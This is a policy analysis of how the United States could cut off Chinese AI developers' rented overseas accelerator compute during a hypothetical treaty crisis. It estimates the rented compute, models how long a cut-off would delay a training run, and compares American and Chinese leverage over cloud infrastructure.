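# Cutting off a rival state's access to rented cloud compute during a treaty crisis

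## What renting accelerators involves, and what a treaty crisis would be

Chinese companies train some of their most capable AI models on American-designed chips that they rent in data centers outside China and use over the internet. The United States government has power over many of the companies that design, sell and run these chips, so it could try to stop the rentals, and it might well want to if a treaty limiting AI training came under strain. The United States and China have no such treaty, so any account of what Washington could do in a treaty crisis rests on current law, existing contracts and past cut-offs.

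### Why developers rent accelerators

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training and use, such as Nvidia's H100 or the B200 from its newer Blackwell generation. Training sets a model's parameters, the numerical values inside it, by repeatedly running text through the model and correcting its errors. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or about 4.8 × 10²⁵, operations. An H100 in practice performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one H100 would need about 3,800 years for the job, and 20,000 of them would need about ten weeks.

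The chips also have to work as one machine. The parameters of this example model, and the running values that training keeps for each one, take up roughly 3.2 trillion bytes, forty times the memory of an H100. Developers therefore split the model across many chips, which must exchange results at every step before they can continue. This requires very fast cabling between servers, so accelerators scattered over several sites are much less useful for training than the same number in one hall. Because parts fail during a long run, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume on other machines.

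The number of chips needed depends on the model. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) considers the 2,300 Blackwell chips that one Shanghai start-up reportedly used through an Indonesian data center. Tan judges that this many chips could fine-tune a frontier model but are orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The claim about training seems too strong as a general statement, though it is probably right for the very largest runs. At a little over twice the speed of an H100, those chips would finish training the example model in about nine months.

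Renting compute means using accelerators that another company owns and runs, either by the hour or under a reservation lasting years. Any developer might prefer this to buying, because it avoids a large upfront expense and the wait for a building and a power connection, and the developer can leave when the contract ends. Chinese developers have a further reason to rent, since the United States bans sales of the most advanced accelerators to China. The best chip Chinese buyers can get under license is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Renting gave them lawful use of better chips. It was legal even inside the United States when Tan wrote in May 2026, though the Commerce Department has since restricted it in a November 16 rule on remote access.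 On Tan's reading, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers there have reserved capacity for five to seven years at a time.

### The companies behind one rental

Suppose a developer in Shanghai rents 10,000 B200s in Malaysia. At least six kinds of company are involved between the chip's design and the finished model, and each could stop something different. The account below is inferred from each company's role, and the details will vary by contract.

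Nvidia, which designs the chips, could refuse to supply more and withhold support and software updates for those already sold, but a cluster already running would mostly keep working. The server maker, a company such as Dell or Supermicro, mounts the accelerators on boards with memory and network equipment. It could withhold spare parts and undelivered servers. Something fails several times a day in a cluster of this size, but most faults disable only a handful of the 10,000 chips, so a lack of spare parts would shrink the cluster over months.

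The owner bought the servers, often with borrowed money, and earns rent from them. It could take them back from whoever runs them, usually by enforcing a contract. The operator runs the data center or cloud service and controls the tenant's access. It holds the administrator accounts and manages the network, so it can lock a tenant out within minutes, more easily than anyone else in the chain. A large cloud company is often both owner and operator. Under co-location the roles are split, with a landlord leasing space, power and cooling to other companies that bring their own servers. The landlord could switch off the electricity to a room, but it doesn't control accounts and may not know what the servers are computing.

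A tenant may rent from a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk from the operator and sells it on. The reseller can block its own customers, but it also makes them harder for the operator to identify, because the operator's records may show only the reseller's name. Operators are supposed to deal with this through know-your-customer checks on who a tenant is and who owns or controls it. Tan notes that shell companies can hide the real owner and virtual private networks can hide where a user is, and an operator cannot suspend a Chinese developer it has not identified.

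The tenant is the customer who uses the rented compute, here the developer in Shanghai. It can stop its own run at any time. It can also copy its checkpoints to other machines while it still has access, so any advance warning of a cut-off helps it.

### Four places where the chips can be

Tan separates clouds based in the United States from clouds in third countries. Who runs the site matters just as much for a cut-off, and combining location with operator gives four cases.

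1. A US operator in the United States. The company, its staff and the chips are all within reach of American courts and investigators. Export law was oddly weak here, at least until November 2026. A sale of chips to a company operating inside the country is not an export, which left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, with few tools. Little is public about how much Chinese firms rent in this way. Tan thinks that some probably do, and that most prefer to go elsewhere because Washington can more easily collect intelligence at home.

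2. A US operator abroad. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, by Tan's count. The parent company has to obey US law, while the building, the local staff and the power supply come under the law of the host country. A host government that objected to a cut-off could make trouble for the operator.

3. A third-country operator, meaning one with its headquarters in neither the United States nor China. The evidence of Chinese use is firmest for data centers outside both countries, and it includes Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider. Washington does not command these companies as it does its own. It can work through the chips, because BIS can attach conditions to the export licenses under which American accelerators leave the country, and an operator that wants more of them has reason to comply.

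4. A Chinese-owned facility abroad. Here the operator is a Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary, and the tenant may be the same group or another Chinese firm. Nobody in charge of the accounts would want to carry out an order from Washington, and Beijing would very likely forbid it. Outsiders still control the supply of new chips, spare parts and software updates, and the host government still has power over the site.

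A company's headquarters do not always show which case applies. Megaspeed International is based in Singapore and supplies computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which would make it a third-country operator. According to Global News, a Chinese executive used to lead it, and US authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. It is hard to predict how such a company would respond to an American request during a crisis just from where it is based.

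### Four ways to deny access

In an account suspension, the operator blocks a tenant's access while the contract continues. Contract termination ends the rental agreement, with whatever notice and claims follow. In a license revocation, a government withdraws an export license on which the supply or use of chips depends. Remote disablement stops or slows a chip from a distance, through its hardware, software or firmware (the basic code stored in the device).

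The word "license" has two meanings in this field. An export license is a government's permission to send controlled goods to a stated buyer, sometimes with conditions on who may use them afterwards. BIS grants these licenses, and anyone who ships without one or breaks its conditions risks civil or criminal penalties. A software license is a private agreement in which a company such as Nvidia allows a customer to use its programs. If the customer keeps using them after the license ends, the company can sue, but the chip keeps running unless the program checks for a valid license and stops working without one. "License revocation" always refers to the export license. A designer that withdrew a software license to make chips stop would be attempting remote disablement.

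### The assumed crisis

A treaty crisis is a period in which one party suspects or alleges a serious breach by the other and the treaty may fail. In a hypothetical example, the United States and China agree by treaty that no developer in either country will carry out a training run that uses more than a fixed number of operations. Each government declares its large clusters, and inspectors may examine them. Washington then alleges that a Chinese developer has exceeded the cap, partly on accelerators that it rents abroad. Beijing denies it. The inspectors have asked for records but have not yet reached a finding.

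Washington would fear breakout, an attempt to do the forbidden training before others can respond. The example run above took ten weeks on 20,000 H100s, so an inspection lasting two or three months could end after the run did. But the developer might be innocent, or the two governments might be reading an unclear clause differently.

The evidence would probably be ambiguous. Tan points out that a developer can spread one large run over several data centers to hide its total compute. Cloud providers can monitor what their customers run, but generally say they do not. An allegation might then rest on electricity use, network traffic or an informant, none of which gives a reliable count of operations.

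Because compute can be rented abroad, the treaty would have to specify whose cap applies when a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia on chips that a Japanese operator runs. If the cap covered only clusters on each party's own soil, a cut-off would stop a run that the treaty allowed. If it covered everything that a party's companies did anywhere, inspectors would need access to data centers in countries that might not have signed the treaty. This report assumes the wider rule, because otherwise Washington could not allege a breach over the rented part of the run.

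### Where US–China talks on AI stand

The two governments have announced nothing close to this treaty. They began setting up a dialogue on AI risks after President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiation, and should not cover export controls.

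The dialogue got a name and a timetable at the leaders' meeting in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported from a White House fact sheet that the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would next meet by November and that the two sides would open a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other. On November 10, Bessent described plans to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

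Six days later the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Global News. The leaders still met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Chinese state media, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the talks, but that neither side announced a breakthrough.

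After the meeting, Trump told reporters on November 20 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content and no date for negotiating them. During the same trip, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A cap on training compute would depend on the same kind of monitoring.

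Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Their trade truce, under which China has suspended some of its limits on rare-earth exports, runs out on January 10, 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

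## How much rented compute could be cut off, and how far the loss would delay a training run

Before deciding on a cut-off, Washington would need to know how much compute Chinese developers rent, where the chips are and who runs them. Only part of this is public. Journalists have uncovered a handful of deals, and researchers have tried to estimate the total. Calculating the delay to a training run is then mostly arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on what other compute the developer could use.

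### The rentals that have come to light

The best-documented rental is ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. Aolani planned to install 500 racks holding about 36,000 B200s, worth some $2.5 billion, for ByteDance's research and development, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. At the time, Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware, or perhaps 3,000 H100s at usual server prices. ByteDance had been renting H100s from it since February 2025. Aolani has a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and its investors include a Singaporean venture-capital firm, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. That makes Aolani a third-country operator. The larger cluster may never be finished, because bankers began reassessing the financing for its chips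 after the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

Tencent gained access to B200s in December 2025 by renting capacity in a data center near Osaka. The commonly cited figure of about 15,000 chips is unconfirmed. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up in Tan's example, reportedly uses about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

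Oracle, an American company, has made larger deals. Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Tencent signed a five-year lease for about 100,000 advanced chips in several of Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers, and that Oracle cancelled it after US officials raised concerns. Neither company disclosed the type of chip. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) noted that ByteDance's contracts with American providers were still running in early November, and that Oracle serves ByteDance from several data centers in Malaysia. ByteDance has reportedly also rented from Oracle inside the United States, but how much is unclear.

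The table sorts these deals by the location of the chips and the nationality of the operator.

| Location and operator | Tenant and provider | Chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US operator in the United States | ByteDance, from Oracle | Number and type unclear | Reportedly in use |
| US operator abroad | ByteDance, from Oracle in Malaysia | Number and type unclear | In use in early November |
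| US operator abroad | Tencent, from Oracle in Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type undisclosed | Cancelled |
| Third-country operator | ByteDance, from Aolani in Malaysia | H100s, perhaps 3,000 | In use since February 2025 |
| Third-country operator | ByteDance, from Aolani in Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Planned, financing in doubt |
| Third-country operator | Tencent, near Osaka | About 15,000 B200s, unconfirmed | In use since December 2025 |
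| Third-country operator | INF Tech, in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Reportedly in use |
| Chinese-owned facility abroad | ByteDance and Alibaba, in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand | 1.12 million H200s | Never licensed |

The last row comes from ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis of the November rule. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for these chips to use in their own data centers, and BIS returned the applications without action.

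Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.3. The third-country rentals that are in use and have published chip counts come to about 42,000 H100 equivalents, and Aolani's planned cluster would add 82,000. Estimates of the total that Chinese firms rent are around a million, so a list of targets drawn up from news reports would miss most of it.

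Much of the rest is probably in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk used the research group Epoch AI's data on large data centers and found that sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October 2026. Three Johor sites, two run by DayOne and one by Bridge Data Centres, held roughly 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. This concentration would make a cut-off easier to organize, but the data may exaggerate it because very large sites are the easiest to track.

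These companies may also be unable to suspend anyone's account. The Singapore-based supplier Megaspeed was once due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity from Bridge. In such a deal, Megaspeed or a company further down the chain, rather than Bridge, controls access to the chips.

Some rentals are known only from accusations. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed that the Beijing developer Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. In the account given by Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), he did not name the cluster's operator or say how many chips it had. The US government may know more than it publishes, but an official needs the operator's name to order a suspension.

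### Estimates of the total

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in a study released in October 2026 that compute accessed remotely through overseas data centers could make up roughly one-third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, Hürriyet Daily News reported. IFP's total for China covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and compute from foreign clouds, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). IFP expected about 65 percent of the 2027 total to come from American-designed chips.

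정's (2026) Korean account of the study, *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, gives the underlying numbers. IFP projected that China's compute would grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, and that the rented part would grow from 1.0 million to 2.8 million. That would bring the rented share to 32 percent, which headlines reported as "one-third". IFP put the current rented share at 24 percent, slightly above the 22 percent that the rounded 2026 totals imply.

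So the one-third is a forecast based on the trend before the November rule. Rented compute accounted for more than 40 percent of the growth that IFP expected in 2027, and much of that growth may not happen now. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put loans on hold. If a treaty crisis came in early 2027, Washington would probably be cutting off closer to one million H100 equivalents than 2.8 million.

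Press reports of the IFP study quoted single figures without an error range, but other estimates suggest the range should be wide. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the rented total between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents, and says the true number is probably near the low end if press reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's total compute in April 2026, using different methods. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst counted the chips in China and those Chinese firms could access abroad, and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. He was confident in this figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of uncertainty about remote access and smuggling.

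ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that China needed about 431,000 H100 equivalents to run its finished models and 128,000 to train new ones. It then assumes that only 20 percent of the country's accelerators were working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million, matching the earlier estimate. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis treats anything from 10 to 30 percent as plausible, and that range would allow totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

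In November ChinaTalk estimated that roughly a fifth of China's compute was rented. Counting only compute that can train the most advanced models, it estimated the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. The higher share is plausible because rented chips tend to be newer and in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk describes these numbers as illustrative.

An official Chinese figure provides a rough check on IFP's total for the end of 2026, which is about 2.6 million H100s without the rented and smuggled chips. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). If the figure counts 16-bit operations, as is usual for training, it also equals about 2.6 million H100s (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). But if it counts 8-bit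 operations, which accelerators perform about twice as fast, it equals only about 1.3 million.

Smuggled chips are mostly inside China, where no foreign operator can switch them off. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the true number is near the top of that range, the rented share is smaller than IFP thinks, and losing it would do less damage.

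A reasonable guess is that Chinese firms now rent about a million H100 equivalents, though the true number could plausibly be half or twice that. A cut-off would stop only part of this. According to ChinaTalk, the reach of the November rule depends on its legal scope, the share of license applications that BIS approves, and leakage through middlemen. Suppose that an order covered 95 percent of the rented compute, officials exempted a fifth of that, and a quarter of the remainder escaped through shell companies. The order would then stop 57 percent of the rented compute (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75). These inputs are invented, but they show how a few modest gaps can leave Chinese firms with nearly half of their rented compute.

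### The delay to a single run

The length of a training run follows from a simple division:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40 percent is a fair result for a large cluster.

A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If Aolani's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s were complete and worked as one machine, it would do 3.24 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at 40 percent utilization. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the size of the earlier example, would take 179 days.

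Suppose the operator blocks the developer on day 90. The developer has a checkpoint and finds other machines that together run at one-third of the speed, for example 12,000 B200s or about 27,000 H100s. The remaining 89 days of work take 266 days, so the run finishes 177 days late, plus however long the move takes.

If the developer has lost the checkpoint, it must start again. The whole run takes 536 days on the slower machines, and the 90 days already spent are wasted. The delay is 447 days plus the time to move.

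In general, if T is the planned length of the run, t the day of the cut-off, r the speed of the replacement as a fraction of the original speed, and m the time to move, then:

delay with a checkpoint = (T − t) × (1/r − 1) + m

delay without a checkpoint = t + T × (1/r − 1) + m

The next table applies this to the 179-day run. It gives the delay in days with a checkpoint, then the delay without one in parentheses. Neither figure includes the time to move.

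| Cut-off | Replacement at half speed | Replacement at one-third speed | Replacement at one-tenth speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 149 (209) | 297 (387) | 1,338 (1,638) |
| Day 90 | 89 (269) | 177 (447) | 798 (1,698) |
| Day 150 | 29 (329) | 57 (507) | 258 (1,758) |

A later cut-off delays a developer with a checkpoint less, because less work remains to be done on slow machines. Washington would probably learn of a forbidden run late, when a cut-off would achieve less. An informant's report, a request for records and a round of diplomacy could easily take 150 of the run's 179 days. A cut-off at that point would delay a developer that could find a third of its old speed elsewhere by 57 days.

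The speed of the replacement compute matters even more, and outsiders can only guess at it. A firm such as ByteDance has large clusters of its own and could postpone other work to free them for the run. A start-up that rents nearly everything might fall to a tenth of its old speed, and would then probably abandon the run or train a smaller model. China has 52 AI computing centers with more than 10,000 accelerators each, according to 24 Chasa, so sites of roughly the right size exist, but it is unclear whether any has suitable chips to spare. Industry insiders told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that the domestic clusters built with smuggled hardware fell far short of demand for training.

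Smaller changes to the assumptions also change the result considerably. At 30 percent utilization, the run takes 238 days, and a cut-off on day 90 delays it by 296 days. At 50 percent, the run takes 143 days and the delay is 106 days. If the developer did all the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers at the original utilization, the run would take 89 days and finish the day before the cut-off. Real runs gain less because some steps need higher precision, but an inspector who assumed 16-bit training could still be wrong by months.

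How much a cut-off can do depends on the size of the run relative to the cluster. The earlier example, at 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would take this cluster 17 days, and no government is likely to detect a run, confirm it, and have an operator act on it in that time. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would need more than seven years for 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so cutting them off would not delay a run of that size. Tencent's Osaka cluster, if it really has 15,000 B200s, would need about 14 months for the same run. For a treaty with a cap in this range, the rentals that matter are those with tens of thousands of modern chips in one place.

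### What a checkpoint is worth

The checkpoint saves t/r days, the difference between the two formulas. In the main example that is 90 × 3, or 270 days, far longer than the delay the cut-off causes a developer that has a checkpoint.

Losing the newest checkpoints would add little to the delay if the developer still had an older one. At a fraction r of the original training speed, each day of lost work takes 1/r days to repeat, so a developer whose latest checkpoint is a week old loses an extra 21 days at one-third speed. To cause the 447-day delay, Washington would have to deprive the developer of every checkpoint, including those made weeks earlier.

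Suspending a developer's account would deprive it of its checkpoints only if it had neglected to keep copies elsewhere. Developers normally save checkpoints to storage next to the cluster because that is quick, and an operator that suspends the account can lock them out of that storage too. But a developer can also send copies to its own country. A full checkpoint takes up about 16 bytes per parameter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Caijing, so a full checkpoint of a model that size would be about 45 trillion bytes. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about ten hours, so a developer that expected a cutoff could send one every day.

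A practical estimate should therefore assume that the checkpoint survives. Washington could still hope that a sudden suspension catches a developer with only an old copy, which would add some weeks to the delay.

The time to move, m, depends mostly on how long the developer takes to find a cluster, clear it of other work, divide the model again among a different number of chips, and make sure that training continues as before. Moving to a similar Nvidia cluster might take days or a few weeks. Moving to Chinese-made accelerators could take months, because engineers would have to rewrite and test much of the low-level software. In the main example, a two-month move would raise the delay from 177 days to about 237.

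### The effect on the country as a whole

If China lost a share s of its accelerators and kept the rest equally busy, work whose pace depends on the number of chips available would take 1/(1 − s) times as long. With a loss of one-third, a year's work would take 18 months. It would take just under 16 months with a loss of 24 percent, IFP's figure for the current share, and 15 months with ChinaTalk's figure of one-fifth.

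This calculation treats China's compute as fixed, but it is growing quickly. IFP projects that, without rented chips, China would have 3.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and 6.0 million a year later. If those projections hold, a China that lost all its rented compute at the end of 2026 would take about five or six months to return to its earlier total of 4.6 million.

ChinaTalk measures delay in the same way, as the extra time China needs to reach a given level of compute. In its model, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little more than a month for each additional 10 percent of the rented pool that the November rule actually stops. If that rate holds throughout, the six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping somewhat more than half of the pool. The model covers only compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The analysts expect a shorter delay in what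 Chinese AI models can do, because developers can also learn from others' existing models.

Adding other measures would lengthen the delay. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, the research firm Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to H200 sales to China, would double the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12, which is the same as halving the compute available to Chinese firms. If Chinese firms lost only their remote access, and with it one-third of their compute, the lead would widen from 6 times to 9, so a sizable part of the effect Rhodium estimates must come from the other two measures.

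A factor of 1.5 may be too low for frontier training, because the national figures also count compute used to run finished models. Several people in the data-center business told Caijing that many Chinese firms train abroad and run their models at home, since running them needs less powerful chips. If so, rented compute makes up a larger share of training than of the total. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

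However, some rented chips are not used for training. The Decoder reported that ByteDance wanted the Aolani cluster partly to serve customers outside China. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a short-video platform, which according to ChinaTalk is probably ByteDance. An unknown share of the capacity DayOne provides to that company may be used only to recommend videos. Cutting off that share would hurt the company's business without slowing a training run.

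China's remaining chips may not be fully used. If ChinaTalk's assumption of 20 percent is roughly right, there is considerable spare capacity, although some of it consists of chips in transit or not yet installed. Firms could also move chips from running models to training them, and accept slower service for their customers. But the spare chips belong to many owners in many places, and Tencent has little reason to lend a cluster to ByteDance. H100 equivalents also measure only peak speed, so a million H100 equivalents made up of older chips with less memory and slower connections would be much less useful for a large run than a million actual H100s.

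Beijing could overcome some of these obstacles for a run it considered important enough. The 36,000 B200s in the example equal about 82,000 H100s, or roughly 2 percent of the 3.6 million H100 equivalents that China would have without its rentals. Matching a third of their speed would take less than 1 percent of that stock. The national average is therefore a poor guide to how far a cut-off would delay the run at issue in a treaty crisis. A cut-off would almost certainly slow Chinese AI development as a whole, but it might not slow a particular run that the government was willing to protect.

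### What Chinese developers expect

Tencent has said that having less compute will probably delay its training, but not by how much. On November 18, 2026, two days after the Commerce Department issued its rule, the company's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China". He said that everyone would have less advanced compute, no matter when they had begun renting or building abroad, and that training timelines for the next versions of Tencent's models would probably be affected, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Lau was in a good position to know, because Tencent had lost the Oracle lease about two weeks earlier. But he was also preparing investors for bad news, which gave him some reason to blame a foreign government for delays that Tencent might have had anyway.

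VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. If compute alone set the pace, a gap twice as long would mean that Moonshot gets at least half of its compute from abroad. This fits the view of Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips than other developers do. An order cutting off overseas compute would therefore hurt some firms much more than others, and the firm that Washington accused of breaking the treaty might be among the least affected.

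It is less clear whether the new restrictions delayed Zhipu, another Beijing developer. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and one source said the restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the model was already behind schedule by November 26, a week after the rule took effect, and some existing operators have until February 17, 2027, to obtain permission to continue. Zhipu may have lost access early because its suppliers were nervous, or the project may have been late for other reasons.

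## Why Washington has more of this leverage than Beijing

Chinese developers rent many of their chips from foreign operators, but no large American developer appears to rent from a Chinese company. American dominance of cloud computing explains only part of Washington's advantage, because most of the Chinese rentals that journalists have uncovered are with third-country operators. Washington's power over those operators comes mainly from its control over the chips they want to buy.

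### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe this kind of leverage in their theory of weaponized interdependence. International payment and data networks tend to grow around a few hubs, usually for ordinary commercial reasons. Banks, for example, prefer a payment network that other banks already use. Once many countries depend on a hub, a government with power over it can use it against them.

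A government with power over a network hub can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The US National Security Agency did this by tapping undersea cables where they came ashore. The government can also have the hub cut someone off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments, which the first Trump administration used to restore a worldwide financial blockade of Iran. SWIFT is a Belgian company, so Washington could not simply give it orders. Washington threatened it with sanctions instead, and SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks. A third-country cloud operator would be in a similar position.

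*Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) applies the theory to cloud computing. Undersea cables used to belong to groups of national telephone companies, but nearly all the transatlantic ones landed at a few places in the United States and Britain, where those two governments could tap them. The big cloud companies have spread their data centers around the world, so their home governments' power over a data center in Malaysia depends on laws that apply to the company's operations abroad.

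Rented accelerators fit the theory less well than payments do. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with the other banks on it, whereas a developer can train a model on any large enough cluster of suitable chips, regardless of who else uses it. If developers stay with their operators mainly because such clusters are scarce, the strongest chokepoint is probably the supply of chips, and a large share of the cloud market gives Washington less power than the comparison with SWIFT suggests.

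### How much of the cloud American companies run

The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon had 26 percent of worldwide cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together, the three American companies had 61 percent of a market worth $167.7 billion that quarter. Alibaba had 4 percent, the same as Oracle, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), and TelecomTV listed Huawei and Tencent at about 1 percent each. These shares include sales inside China, where the three Chinese companies do most of their business, so their share of the market elsewhere must be smaller.

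Only about a third of this revenue comes from services specific to AI, so physical sites and chips are also relevant. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted availability zones, the separate groups of data centers that make up a cloud company's presence in a region. They found an average of 5.9 American zones and 2.6 Chinese ones across 37 countries other than the United States and China. They also counted hubs with specialized AI chips, in a study that The Decoder reported. Epoch AI estimates how much AI compute the largest companies own.

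| Measure | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 61% (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | About 6% (Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent) |
| Cloud zones in 37 other countries, October 2023 | About 219 | About 97 |
| AI hubs worldwide | 87 | 39 |
| Ownership of the world's AI compute, around the end of 2025 | 71% (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle) | Perhaps 9%, including smuggled chips |

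American companies lead Chinese ones by about ten to one in revenue but only a little over two to one in zones and hubs. A zone counts once whether it holds a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand, so site counts probably make the Chinese companies look stronger than they are. Still, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have built data centers in many countries, and a customer there who wanted to avoid American companies would often have an alternative.

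The last Chinese figure is a rough calculation from ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate, but two other estimates also put China far behind the United States. If Chinese firms have 2.8 million H100 equivalents and rent about one million of them, they own 1.8 million, or 9 percent of a world total of around 20 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts projected Chinese ownership in 2026 lower, at less than 5 percent of the American total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives a higher figure, 11 percent of the world total, but it measures compute by the electricity the chips use, which raises China's share because Chinese-made chips do less work per watt.

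The American figure has risen from 63 percent at the start of 2024 to 71 percent, but it overstates how much compute American companies can rent out. Meta has no cloud business, and Google uses many of its chips for its own models and products. Epoch AI's data also doesn't record where the chips are, and some of the American companies' chips are in countries whose governments could object to a cut-off.

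### Who rents to Chinese developers

A cut-off depends on who controls Chinese tenants' accounts, and market share is a poor guide to that. Amazon has the largest share of the cloud market but appears in none of the known large accelerator rentals. Oracle has 4 percent but has made the biggest known deals. Aolani, which rents H100s to ByteDance in Malaysia, is too small to appear in Synergy's published ranking.

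Most known rental deals are with third-country operators. TechSpot also describes Chinese developers leasing capacity in Southeast Asia from non-Chinese companies that own and run the facilities. A data-center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for customers who wanted the best hardware and had to comply with export rules.

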